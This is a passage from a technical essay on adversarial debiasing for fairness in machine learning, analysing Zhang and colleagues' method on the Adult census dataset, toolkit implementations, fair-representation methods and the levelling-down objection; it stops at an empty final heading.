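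In the test-set counts for the unadjusted Adult model, H(A) for sex is 0.636. Knowing the true label lowers it to 0.611, and also knowing the model's decision lowers it to 0.604. So once the true label is known, the decisions of a model with an AOD of −0.075 reduce uncertainty about sex by less than 0.01. The scores contain more detail than the decisions and could reveal more, but an adversary that is poorly trained or has the wrong form can easily miss an advantage this small.

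This part of the proof covers what holds if the adversary ends up with no advantage. A separate proposition gives conditions under which training reaches that point. It assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights (roughly, a bowl with a single bottom) and concave in the predictor's (roughly, a dome). It also assumes that both models converge, and that some setting of the predictor's weights gives everyone the same output. Finally, the adversary must have a setting that ignores the score and does as well as possible against that constant output.

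Under these assumptions, the adversary's final loss can't be higher than it would be without the score, because the adversary can ignore the score. The loss can't be lower either, because the predictor can move towards giving everyone the same score. The adversary therefore ends with no advantage from the score.

Neural networks rarely meet the convexity and concavity conditions. Zhang and colleagues concede this in a footnote but say that no proof would work without such assumptions. They also say that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory and in practice. The proposition explains why the method might work for a real model, but showing that it did work requires measuring the results on test data.

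The method also depends on the strength of the adversary, because it can remove only the kinds of relationship between score and group that the adversary can detect. A linear least-squares adversary, for example, ensures that the score has no linear relationship with the group, but other relationships can remain undetected. This limits the claim that the method works unchanged for continuous attributes such as age. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* restricts the simple version to binary attributes, because that version doesn't generally produce equalised odds for continuous ones. Madras and colleagues prove a related upper bound on the equalised-odds gap, which assumes the best possible adversary.

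The guarantee also does not cover accuracy. A predictor that gives everyone the same score provides the adversary with no information, so it meets the criterion perfectly, as does the program that always predicts a low income. Zhang and colleagues argue that the predictor should still perform well because training also lowers its prediction loss. This is reasonable, but they do not prove it.

### Training on scores and measuring decisions

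The adversary takes the classifier's score as input, rather than its decision, because gradients cannot pass through a threshold. Raising someone's score from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the decision unchanged, so a loss based on decisions would be flat almost everywhere. AOD, however, depends only on which side of the threshold each person's score falls.

If the score is independent of the group among people with the same label, every threshold gives equal error rates. If it is only partly independent, error rates can differ even when the adversary cannot use the score to predict the group. Suppose four high-earning women have scores of 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.85, and four high-earning men all have scores of 0.55. An adversary that runs a logistic regression on the score does no better than a constant guess, because both groups average 0.55 and such a model can improve on a constant guess only if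 the averages differ. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rate is 25% for women and 100% for men.

The same problem can arise in methods that penalise differences in scores without an adversary. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) gives an example in which the score-based measure is 0 but the gap in positive decisions is 0.25. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) finds that the mismatch tends to be larger for unbounded measures than for those that pass scores through a sigmoid. Because of this mismatch, models in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) that were trained to stay within a set limit on disparity ended up far from that limit until the researchers rescaled the score-based measure. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) warns that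 shrinking a penalty on average scores does not necessarily shrink the gap in decisions.

These papers mostly concern demographic parity, but their reasoning also applies to equalised odds, as the example of the eight invented high earners shows. A low adversary advantage during training is therefore weak evidence that the average odds difference is low.

### The adversary used on Adult

Zhang and colleagues designed their Adult adversary with this problem in mind. It first sharpens the score q:

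s = σ((1 + |c|) × σ⁻¹(q))

Here σ⁻¹ undoes the sigmoid, and c is a number the adversary learns. When c is 0, s equals q. As c grows, scores above 0.5 move towards 1 and scores below 0.5 move towards 0, so s gets closer to the decision. With c = 9, a score of 0.55 becomes 0.88 and a score of 0.45 becomes 0.12. The average sharpened score is then 0.34 for the four women above and 0.88 for the four men, a difference the adversary can easily use. The 1 in the formula keeps the multiplier from reaching zero, where the score would have no effect and the adversary might get stuck.

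The adversary then combines the sharpened score with the true label y:

log-odds of being a man = u₁s + u₂sy + u₃s(1 − y) + b

The adversary learns the numbers u₁, u₂, u₃ and b. The stated aim was for it to be able to learn any rule based on the true label and the decision. Such a rule needs four independent values, one for each combination of label and decision.

The formula has a separate slope for each label but only one intercept, b, because the label appears only in products with s. The log-odds are (u₁ + u₂)s + b for high earners and (u₁ + u₃)s + b for low earners. As s approaches zero, both expressions approach b, so the adversary's guesses for the two groups converge even though the label is one of its inputs.

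The unadjusted Adult model shows what this hides:

| True income | Decision | Share who are men |
|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | Positive | 86.4% |
| $50,000 or less | Positive | 85.3% |
| Above $50,000 | Negative | 81.8% |
| $50,000 or less | Negative | 59.5% |

With strong sharpening, everyone who gets a negative decision has an s near zero. The adversary must therefore make the same prediction for the last two rows, and the best one is their combined share, 61.9%. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the adversary can't learn the relationship between income and sex for people with very low scores, although they write that it will learn this relationship regardless of what the predictor does.

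This limit also changes the target of training. The predictor's update raises the adversary's loss, which is highest when the adversary can do no better than guess the overall share of men, 66.7%, for everyone. With strong sharpening, that requires men to make up 66.7% of the people with negative decisions, and therefore 66.7% of those with positive decisions. Women and men then receive positive predictions at the same rate, which is demographic parity. The result doesn't depend on extreme sharpening, because for any value of c, the adversary's best guess is the same for everyone only if women and men have the same average s.

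A model that satisfies equalised odds generally leaves this adversary with an advantage. Men would make up 84.7% of the model's true positives, the same as their share of all high earners, and 61.2% of its false positives. To bring both shares to 66.7%, the predictor would have to identify high-earning women at about 2.75 times the rate for high-earning men. Training against this adversary can therefore push the predictor past equalised odds and reverse the TPR gap.

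The formula also breaks a condition of the convergence guarantee. If the predictor gives everyone the same score, s is a constant above zero, and the adversary can use its products with y to reach a loss of 0.611. An adversary that ignores the score also ignores the label, so its loss is at least 0.636. The proof requires these two losses to be equal.

Adding y to the formula as a separate term would fix this. The adversary would then have a fourth value and could learn the relationship between income and sex without using the score. These points follow from the printed formula, and Zhang and colleagues do not discuss them. Equalised odds is still possible despite the limit, because the predictor's own loss pushes in other directions and training can stop at a favourable point. Their final Adult model came close to equal error rates.

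### Raising the adversary weight

Zhang and colleagues report that their first attempts to train that model ran into local minima, settings that no small change appears to improve, and that the resulting models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. The missing fourth value may have contributed to this result, but no experiment here separates its effect from that of the local minima.

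Their remedy was to increase the adversary weight during training. At step t they set

α = √t and η proportional to 1/t

The adversary weight α grows from 10 at step t = 100 to 100 at step 10,000, while the step size η shrinks to a hundredth of its value. Their product αη shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so the changes made to raise the adversary's loss still get smaller over time. Without the falling step size, the growing α could make training diverge, with the predictor's weights swinging further and further from a solution. The schedule lets the predictor learn mainly about income at first and puts more emphasis on fairness later. The predictor enforced equalised odds more strictly with this schedule.

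Zhang and colleagues call the method "often touchy" and warn that the wrong settings quickly make it diverge. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) suggests that the difficulty of adversarial training explains why the method's accuracy on Adult varied more between runs than that of two simpler methods.

### How AIF360 and Fairlearn implement the method

Many people use the method through a toolkit, and the toolkits' versions differ from the original:

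| | Zhang and colleagues, on Adult | AIF360, original class | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Logistic regression | One hidden layer of 200 units | Chosen by the user; no hidden layer by default |
| Adversary weight | √t | Fixed, 0.1 by default | Fixed unless the user adds a schedule; 1.0 by default |
| Criterion | Equalised odds | Not selectable | Demographic parity by default; equalised odds optional |
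| Passes through the data | Not stated | 50 by default | 1 by default |

The original class in AIF360 has no option for a rising adversary weight. With its default settings, training on Adult's 32,561 training records takes about 12,700 steps. By then the schedule of Zhang and colleagues would have raised the weight to about 113, over a thousand times the toolkit's default of 0.1. The two weights aren't perfectly comparable, because the step sizes and predictors also differ, but a result from the default settings tests a much weaker push towards fairness. AIF360 also has a newer class for use with the machine-learning library scikit-learn. It has the same default weight, but setting the weight to "None" gives the rising schedule.

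AIF360's code uses the same adversary as the Adult experiment, including its single b, so the limit derived above applies to it too. The code calculates the projection separately for each block of the predictor's weights, then passes the result to Adam. After training, it turns scores into decisions at a threshold of 0.5.

*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standardised summaries of debiasing methods, classes AIF360's version as a method for demographic parity. The adversary does receive true labels, as it would in a method for equalised odds. But it receives them in a form that leaves it with the least information when the classifier satisfies demographic parity, so the classification may be a better guide to the code's behaviour than its inputs are.

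A demonstration on Adult in *Orange Fairness* (Mervič, 2023) fits that reading. Orange is a data-analysis program that runs AIF360's code. With debiasing on, the difference between women's and men's rates of positive prediction went from −0.178 to 0.008, almost exactly demographic parity. AOD went from −0.101 to 0.190, ending further from zero than it began. The TPR gap reversed from −0.127 to 0.343, so the model now found high-earning women far more often than high-earning men. The derivation predicts this reversal but not the FPR gap, which also ended slightly in women's favour, at 0.037, although the adversary's formula alone would push it the other way. Mervič attributes the result to the implementation's focus on balancing outcomes. This is one demonstration with one set of settings, but it gives anyone using this code to reduce AOD a reason to check that AOD has moved closer to zero.

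Fairlearn gives the adversary the true label as a separate input when the user selects equalised odds, which avoids the missing fourth value. But an adversary with no hidden layer can still miss differences between groups. It adds a multiple of the score to a multiple of the label, so it has to treat a given score difference the same way for both labels. If women have higher average scores than men among high earners and lower ones among everyone else, the two differences can cancel, so that the score doesn't improve the adversary's predictions, much as opposite gaps cancel in AOD. With the proportions in Adult's test set, a difference of six units among high earners would offset an opposite difference of about one unit among the rest. A small hidden layer lets the adversary treat the two labels differently. Fairlearn's guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*, uses a hidden layer with three units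 in its examples.

The guide also warns of mode collapse, in which the predictor gives nearly everyone the same output. The theoretical guarantee permits such a constant predictor, and Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* describes mode collapse as a real problem on the Adult dataset.

Fairlearn's two worked examples on the Adult dataset, both aimed at demographic parity, show how much the settings can matter. One of them, *Basics & Model Specification of AdversarialFairness*, keeps the adversary weight at 1.0 and trains for a single pass through the data. The resulting model predicts an income above $50,000 for 2% of women and 52% of men. That gap is almost three times as large as the gap in Zhang and colleagues' unadjusted logistic regression, though Fairlearn's example uses a different model and data split.

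Fairlearn's fine-tuning example sets the adversary weight to 0.3√t, lowers the step size as training goes on, and uses a larger predictor. It checks the model every 50 steps and stops training when accuracy is above 80%, the gap in positive predictions is below 0.03, and neither outcome accounts for more than 99% of predictions. The last condition guards against mode collapse. The finished model predicts a high income for 7% of women and 10% of men, with an accuracy of 80.6%. The gap was 0.0035 at the check that ended training, but 0.033 on the held-out test data, just over the 0.03 limit.

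## Adversaries that read a network's internal representation

Zhang and colleagues' adversary receives one number about each person, the predictor's score. In the other main design, the adversary receives the output of a hidden layer, a list of numbers called the representation. An encoder computes the representation from the person's features, and a classifier turns it into a score. The goal of training is a representation that helps the classifier predict income but doesn't help the adversary predict sex.

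The main reason for this change is that representations can be reused. Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who sells representations to a company that trains its own models on them. An adversary that receives only one classifier's score can't prevent unfairness in the classifiers the company trains later. If the representation itself contains no information about the group, no classifier built on it can favour one group, even if the company wants it to.

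### Reversing the gradient

As in the score-based method, the adversary's weights must change to lower its loss and the encoder's to raise it. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a simple way to do both at once, the gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary. When the network makes a prediction, the layer passes the representation on unchanged. When training sends gradients back through the network, the layer multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. With g and h as the gradients of the classifier's and adversary's losses with respect to the encoder's weights W, the update is

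W ← W − η × (g − λh)

Here λ is the adversary weight. This is the rule without the projection from the earlier two-weight example, so it has the weaknesses described there.

The reversal layer was originally designed to help a model trained on one source of data work on another, so the adversary predicted the source instead of the group. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) applied this idea to fairness, but alternated between updating the adversary and the other networks instead of using the reversal layer. They aimed for demographic parity. On the Adult dataset, they compared their method with an earlier one that represents people by clusters, scoring both by accuracy minus a multiple of the gap in positive predictions between groups. Their method scored higher for every multiple they tried from 0 to 3. They also found that a very good adversary gives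 the encoder weak gradients, while a very poor one gives it uninformative gradients.

Some early work gave the adversary only the classifier's output. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) did this in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, noting that the adversary could read a hidden layer but didn't need to. They wanted to make particle-physics classifiers insensitive to uncertain experimental conditions. They prove that the ideal solution is both optimally accurate and independent of those conditions, if such a classifier exists. Otherwise, λ sets the compromise between accuracy and independence.

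### How the adversary's training data affects the result

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, applied gradient reversal to the Adult dataset, using a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. They trained the adversary on separate sets of only 500 to 4,000 records because organisations often don't know most people's protected attribute. In most cases, training it on even 500 records, about 1.5% of the training data, noticeably reduced the gaps between women and men.

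Without an adversary, their network had an accuracy of 0.8233, an absolute FPR gap of 0.1076 and an absolute TPR gap of 0.0589. Its average absolute odds difference was therefore 0.083, close to the 0.075 of Zhang and colleagues' unadjusted logistic regression. But the network was 3.7 percentage points less accurate than that simpler model, so any loss of accuracy is measured against a fairly weak baseline.

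Raising the adversary weight generally narrowed the gaps and lowered accuracy. Beutel and colleagues plotted these results as curves, without a table of accuracy at each weight. They also report that tuning the weight more finely gave better trade-offs.

The balance of the adversary's data mattered more than its size. Using equal numbers of women and men improved every fairness measure more than the dataset's natural two-to-one ratio did, and results varied less over ten runs, but accuracy also fell further. Balancing may therefore act partly like a higher adversary weight, and comparing balanced and unbalanced data at the same weight doesn't show which gives more fairness for a given loss of accuracy.

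The mix of true labels in the adversary's training data affected which gap narrowed. Training the adversary only on high earners narrowed the TPR gap most, and training it only on low earners narrowed the FPR gap most. Training it on both improved all measures. Beutel and colleagues associate this mixture with demographic parity, which is correct if it contains high and low earners in the same proportions as the population.

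The target changes if all four combinations of sex and income are equally common in the adversary's data. Both sexes then have a base rate of 50% in that data, which makes signed AOD equal to the gap between their rates of positive predictions. If the representation contains no information about sex in such data, every classifier built on it would have an AOD of zero there, although this could still result from TPR and FPR gaps of opposite sign cancelling out.

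### A limit on the error-rate gaps

Madras and colleagues call their method LAFTR, for Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations. For equalised odds, the adversary receives the representation and the true label and guesses each person's group. Its objective adds up the shares of correct guesses in the four combinations of group and label:

adversary's objective = (sum of the four shares) − 2

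An adversary with no useful information gets 0, and a perfect one gets 2.

The proof that this limits unfairness relies on an adversary being able to copy any classifier that uses the representation, by guessing "man" after each positive decision and "woman" after each negative one. If it copied Zhang and colleagues' unadjusted logistic regression, the adversary would guess correctly for 63.3% of high-earning men, 44.9% of high-earning women, 9.2% of lower-earning men and 97.5% of lower-earning women. These shares add up to 2.149, and subtracting 2 gives an objective of 0.149, which is the TPR gap plus the FPR gap. If either gap favoured women, the adversary could swap its guesses for that income group.

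The best possible adversary does at least as well as this copy, so its objective is an upper limit on the sum of the two absolute gaps for every classifier that uses the representation. Half of that objective is an upper limit on the average absolute odds difference. If the best adversary's objective were 0.04, no such classifier could have an average absolute odds difference above 0.02.

The copying adversary needs only the classifier's decisions and the true labels, so an adversary that reads the hidden layer gives no stronger guarantee for one fixed classifier. The extra protection covers other classifiers that someone might build later. It may reduce accuracy, because the encoder has to remove information that the fixed classifier could have used harmlessly. Beutel and colleagues also warn that requiring an unbiased representation is stricter than requiring equal outcomes and may reduce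 accuracy.

LAFTR averages the adversary's errors within each group because cross-entropy can favour the larger group. Madras and colleagues give an example in which the representation is a single bit and 95% of people belong to group 0. The bit is 1 for 40% of group 1 but only 3% of group 0, a gap of 0.37. A cross-entropy adversary guesses group 0 for everyone, because group 0 is more likely whichever value the bit takes. Its guesses therefore don't reveal the gap, whereas averaging within groups does. The example somewhat overstates the problem, since the cross-entropy adversary's probabilities do change with the bit and training would respond to them.

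On Adult, Madras and colleagues trained an encoder, froze it, and then trained a new classifier on its output without fairness adjustment. When they required a small gap on a fairness criterion, the most accurate classifiers usually came from encoders trained for that criterion. Elsewhere the results were uneven, which they attributed to unstable training. They also published curves instead of a table. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that LAFTR's performance on Adult depends heavily on settings such as batch size and learning rate.

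### Separate adversaries for each true label

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a representation is completely independent of the group, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. In the version of Adult that Zhao and his co-authors used later, the base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so the minimum sum is 19.6% (calculated from unrounded rates). The unadjusted logistic regression has error rates of 17.4% for men and 7.1% for women, which already add up to 24.5%. The bound therefore doesn't by itself show that a realistic classifier must become less accurate.

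Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, avoid this bound by comparing only people with the same true label. They train one adversary on high earners and another on everyone else. If no adversary could predict sex better than chance in either group, the representation has the same distribution for women and men with the same label, and every classifier built on it satisfies equalised odds. The two adversaries also avoid the problem of the missing fourth value in Zhang and colleagues' formula, because each has its own intercept.

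The full method, CFAIR, also trains the classifier on a balanced loss that gives both labels equal total weight. Only 24.6% of people in this data are high earners, so a mistake about one of them counts about three times as much as a mistake about someone else. The purpose is to make accuracy equal for women and men as well. Under equalised odds,

difference in error rates = difference in base rates × |FPR − false negative rate|

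The unadjusted logistic regression has an overall FPR of 6.6% and a false negative rate of 37.9%. If both sexes had those rates, men's error rate would still be about 6 percentage points higher than women's. For accuracy to be equal too, the FPR would also have to equal the false negative rate, which on Adult would mean many more false positives.

The Adult results fit this explanation. CFAIR reduced the difference in error rates almost to zero at an adversary weight of 1,000, while every other method left it at around 0.12. But CFAIR had a higher combined error. LAFTR and a variant of CFAIR with the same two adversaries but an ordinary income loss also achieved small equalised-odds gaps, so Zhao and colleagues attribute much of CFAIR's lost accuracy to its balanced loss. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending in which 46.7% of labels are positive, CFAIR lost the least accuracy of the methods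 they compared. Much of its drop in accuracy on Adult therefore seems to come from pursuing equal accuracy as well as equalised odds.

### Testing with a fresh adversary

All these guarantees assume the best possible adversary, but training uses one particular network as the adversary, and it has to keep adapting as the encoder changes. The encoder can raise the adversary's loss either by removing information about the group or by putting it in a form that the adversary doesn't currently detect. Both lower the adversary's success rate during training, so a low rate doesn't establish that the information has been removed.

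A simple test for remaining information about a protected attribute is to freeze the encoder and train a new adversary on its output. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) did this with tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, using data where guessing gives 50% accuracy. After 50 passes through the training data, the original adversary predicted the writer's race with 49.0% accuracy, but a new network with the same design, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%. In another task, a new network reached 63.1%. Without adversarial training, the figures were 64.5% and 71.5%, so the training had removed some of the information. Larger adversaries, higher weights and several adversaries at once all helped, but none removed all of the information.

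A similar failure occurred on the Adult dataset. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) tested two adversarial methods using new classifiers with the same design as the adversary. These classifiers could not predict the protected attribute at all from the raw representation, but they could once the researchers rescaled the representation's values to a standard range, so the information was still there. Adding a similar rescaling step to the adversary during training made little difference.

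Accuracy in tests like these should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. Two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so always guessing "man" is about 67% accurate. In *Adversarial training approach for local data debiasing*, Aïvodji, Bidet and colleagues (2019) recommend using the balanced error rate instead of accuracy, because it is 50% for a guesser with no information about the group, whatever the group sizes.

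For equalised odds, the test also has to compare people with the same true label. Suppose a representation contained only the true income label. Every classifier built on it would satisfy equalised odds, but guessing "man" for each high earner and "woman" for everyone else would correctly identify 30% of men and 89% of women. This balanced accuracy of 60% would arise only because the base rates differ.

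Recovering an attribute from a representation also does not prove that a particular classifier uses it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compared image models trained on biased data with models trained on balanced data. The attribute was about equally easy to recover from both, although the balanced model did much better on its worst-served group. For a finished classifier, AOD measured on test data is more informative than a fresh adversary. A fresh adversary matters when other people will train new models on the representation, or when someone relies on a guarantee like LAFTR's.

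### What recent work has kept and replaced

Gradient reversal is still used, now often in much larger models. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to a model that represents new tables without further training. The researchers then trained a new classifier of a different type, XGBoost, to recover the protected attribute. At an adversary weight of 25, XGBoost's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other) was 0.542, where 0.5 is guessing. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) applies gradient reversal to a language model's representations and also measures how well a separate probe can recover race.

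Adversarially trained networks can still leak protected attributes. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions got worse during training, but a new logistic regression still recovered considerable information about the protected attributes. *RESFL* (2025), which uses gradient reversal to train a shared model across many devices, proves a limit on this leakage, but only if the adversary can represent any relationship.

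Some researchers now combine an adversary with other methods. Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, use an adversary to hide the protected attribute and add a separate penalty for differences in average scores between groups. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) checks a candidate representation by training an adversary to find the largest demographic parity gap it can, then applying a statistical test to that gap.

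Other methods do without an adversary. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, replaced it with a single, directly optimised objective and matched or exceeded the performance of adversarial methods. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) trained an adversarial method on artificial data from 100 random starting points and found that it rarely hid group membership completely, while the paper's own non-adversarial method did so reliably. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) also avoids adversaries, citing their instability and lack of formal guarantees.

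## What the original Adult experiment gained and lost

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on Adult by training one logistic regression with an adversary and one without. Both models used every feature except the census weight, with age divided into bands and sex among the inputs. On the 16,281 people in the test set, the two models made these predictions:

| | Without adversary | With adversary | Change |
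|---|---|---|---|
| Women, true positives | 325 | 327 | +2 |
| Women, false negatives | 265 | 263 | −2 |
| Women, false positives | 120 | 313 | +193 |
| Women, true negatives | 4,711 | 4,518 | −193 |
| Men, true positives | 2,062 | 1,840 | −222 |
| Men, false negatives | 1,194 | 1,416 | +222 |
| Men, false positives | 697 | 533 | −164 |
| Men, true negatives | 6,907 | 7,071 | +164 |

The changes are net figures. Women's true positives rose by 2, for example, but some high-earning women may have gained a positive prediction while others lost one.

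### How close the error rates came

With the adversary, the FPR was 0.0648 for women and 0.0701 for men, and the TPR was 0.5542 for women and 0.5651 for men. Therefore

AOD = ½ × [(0.0648 − 0.0701) + (0.5542 − 0.5651)] = −0.008

Without the adversary, AOD was −0.075, and adversarial training removed about nine tenths of it. The gaps in true and false positive rates both shrank, and both still slightly favour men, so the low AOD does not come from opposite gaps cancelling out.

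Women and men still receive positive predictions at different rates after debiasing. The share predicted positive rose from 8.2% to 11.8% for women and fell from 25.4% to 21.9% for men. Equalised odds allows this difference because a larger share of men than women in the data have a positive label. If both sexes had the debiased model's overall TPR and FPR, the gap in positive predictions would still be about 9.5 percentage points, close to the actual 10.0.

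Zhang and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences in error rates were statistically significant. The p-value was 0.25 for the FPR gap and 0.62 for the TPR gap. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the true gap were zero. The test found no clear evidence of a difference, but that is not evidence that the rates are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the TPR gap runs from 5.4 points in men's favour to 3.3 points in women's. With only 590 high-earning women in the test set, the test would miss a true gap of four points more than half the time.

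The interval for AOD runs from about −0.030 to 0.014. It excludes the original −0.075, so sampling error in the test set can't explain the improvement.

The bigger uncertainty comes from training. Zhang and colleagues trained each version once, so their results don't show how much AOD or accuracy would vary between runs. They also chose the rising adversary weight after earlier attempts fell short, and they mention no separate validation data for choosing such settings. If they used the test set instead, the published figures are probably somewhat better than the method would achieve on new data.

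They also conclude that their method equalises error rates better than Beutel and colleagues' earlier method, but the figures behind this comparison are doubtful. The rates they list for the earlier model without an adversary imply an FPR gap of 0.068 and a TPR gap of 0.118, whereas Beutel and colleagues' own paper gives 0.108 and 0.059 respectively.

### Where the extra errors fell

Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, which Zhang and colleagues call a small effect. The debiased model made 249 more errors and lost about a sixth of the original model's accuracy advantage over always predicting a low income.

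The debiased model produced 193 more false positives among women and 164 fewer among men, so the total rose by only 29. False negatives rose by 220 across both sexes. The totals alone therefore make it seem that the debiased model mostly misses more high earners.

Women make up a third of the test set but account for 191 of the 249 extra errors. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 89.4% for women and from 82.6% to 82.1% for men. Predicting a low income for every woman would be correct for 4,831 of them. The original model was correct for 205 more, and the debiased model for only 14 more.

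Balanced accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.8%, about twice the fall in ordinary accuracy, because most of the extra errors are missed high earners.

The TPR gap narrowed almost entirely because men's TPR fell by 6.8 points, from 63.3% to 56.5%. Women's TPR rose by only 0.3 points, from 55.1% to 55.4%, so a high-earning woman was hardly more likely to get a correct prediction than before. The FPR gap narrowed because women's rate rose by 4.0 points and men's fell by 2.2.

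### Who benefits

Whether women gained depends on how a false positive affects the person who receives it. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, compare an employer that uses a model to choose candidates for interview with a lender that uses one to approve loans. Every candidate would benefit from being interviewed, but a loan helps only applicants who can repay it and harms those who will default.

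If the income label stands in for job performance in the first case and for repayment in the second, the same predictions have different effects:

| Net change in positive predictions | Interviews | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| 193 more lower-earning women | Gain | Harm |
| 2 more high-earning women | Gain | Gain |
| 222 fewer high-earning men | Loss | Loss |
| 164 fewer lower-earning men | Loss | Harm avoided |

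If the model decides who gets an interview, women gain 195 invitations and men lose 386. If it decides who gets a loan, 193 more women borrow money they can't repay, and only 2 more women get a loan they can repay. In the loan case, the method makes women worse off as a group, although it was meant to make the model fairer to them. Weerts and colleagues warn that enforcing a fairness metric can harm the people it was intended to protect.

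AOD is −0.008 in both cases, because its formula does not include the consequences of a decision.

### The levelling-down objection

Men's losses raise a separate problem. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that many fairness methods close gaps by "levelling down", either making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group or making every group worse off. They count a loss to one group as levelling down if the other group's gain did not depend on it.

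*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the objection to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who raised it in 1995 against the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, it seems that making some people worse off could be an improvement even when nobody gains.

The published counts allow a rough test of whether this happened on Adult. Suppose a decision-maker used the debiased model for women and kept the original model for men. Accuracy would be 84.8%, slightly higher than the 84.5% from using the debiased model for everyone, but AOD would be −0.053. Using the debiased model for men as well moves AOD to −0.008, but men lose a net 386 positive predictions, 222 of them correct, and no woman's prediction changes. If a positive prediction is a benefit, this part of the change is levelling down.

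The conclusion could be different if the number of positive predictions were fixed. An employer with 100 interview slots can't invite more women without inviting fewer men. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses that such a limit makes unavoidable from losses caused by the fairness method. On Adult, however, the total number of positive predictions fell from 3,204 to 3,013, because men lost 386 and women gained only 195, about half as many.

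Levelling down also occurs outside benchmarks. Meta changed how it delivers advertisements as part of a legal settlement over discrimination. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system reduced the disparities the settlement measures but made advertising more expensive, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement's metrics allowed this because they set no minimum for how many people had to see the advertisements.

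### Is levelling down typical?

One reply to the objection is that fairness methods usually help the worse-off group when the data are tables of features, as in Adult. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight methods on five such datasets, including Adult. They combined the datasets' protected attributes with four types of model to make 32 tasks, each with a single protected attribute, and ran each method 20 times on each task. With adversarial debiasing, the privileged group's average TPR fell from 0.704 to 0.654, while the unprivileged group's rose from 0.605 to 0.649.

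On average, the unprivileged group gained almost as much as the privileged group lost, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. But the results varied widely across tasks. The unprivileged group's TPR rose significantly in 16 of the 32 tasks, did not change significantly in 12, and fell significantly in 4.

Chen, Li and their co-authors call this pattern zero-sum and contrast it with levelling down, which earlier researchers found in image and language tasks. They suggest that the large models used for images fit their training data almost perfectly under a fairness constraint and then do worse for everyone on new data.

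A zero-sum pattern can still involve levelling down as Mittelstadt and his co-authors define it, because one group's loss may not be necessary for the other's gain. Chen, Li and their co-authors tested this too, by applying MirrorFair, the most effective of the eight methods, only to the unprivileged group and leaving predictions for the privileged group unchanged. The unprivileged group kept its gains in nearly every task, and accuracy did not change significantly in 28 of the 32. Much of the privileged group's loss had therefore been avoidable. Although this change made one group better off and the other no worse off, AOD was significantly worse in 12 tasks and better in only 1, because the privileged group kept its advantage.

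Other methods can level down much more severely. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined a method that chooses decision thresholds to satisfy equalised odds. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points overall, and by similar amounts for every combination of race and sex. The paper attributes the drop to equalised odds, under which no group can do better than the rates achievable for the group whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

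### Can levelling down be justified?

Philosophers can accept that levelling down happens without concluding that equality is worthless. The levelling-down objection seems to assume that an outcome can't be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. Temkin (2003) challenges that assumption in *Egalitarianism Defended*. If unfair inequality is bad in itself, reducing it improves an outcome in one respect even when nobody benefits.

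An egalitarian can accept this reply and still think that a smaller TPR gap in the Adult result is not worth 222 missed high earners. The reply shows only that the smaller gap may have some value.

Equal error rates could also be something decision-makers owe people. On this view, a lender wrongs women if it recognises creditworthy men more reliably than creditworthy women, even if closing that gap would make nobody better off. But the lender could also close the gap by turning away more creditworthy men, and the women it had wrongly refused would still not get their loans.

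Thomsen agrees with the objection in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, arguing that unequal rates of positive predictions, unequal accuracy and unequal proportions of the two kinds of error are not bad in themselves. Thomsen extends the argument to differences in true positive rate. In Thomsen's view, when a system that ignores group membership still disadvantages a group, this is bad because of the harm it causes.

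A harm-based view explains why the interview and loan cases differ. It also means that counting the people affected is not enough to judge the Adult result, because the same decision can harm members of a vulnerable group more. If being turned down for an interview harms women more than it harms men, 195 more invitations for women might outweigh 386 fewer for men. The Adult data contain no information about such effects.

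### Raising the lower rate instead

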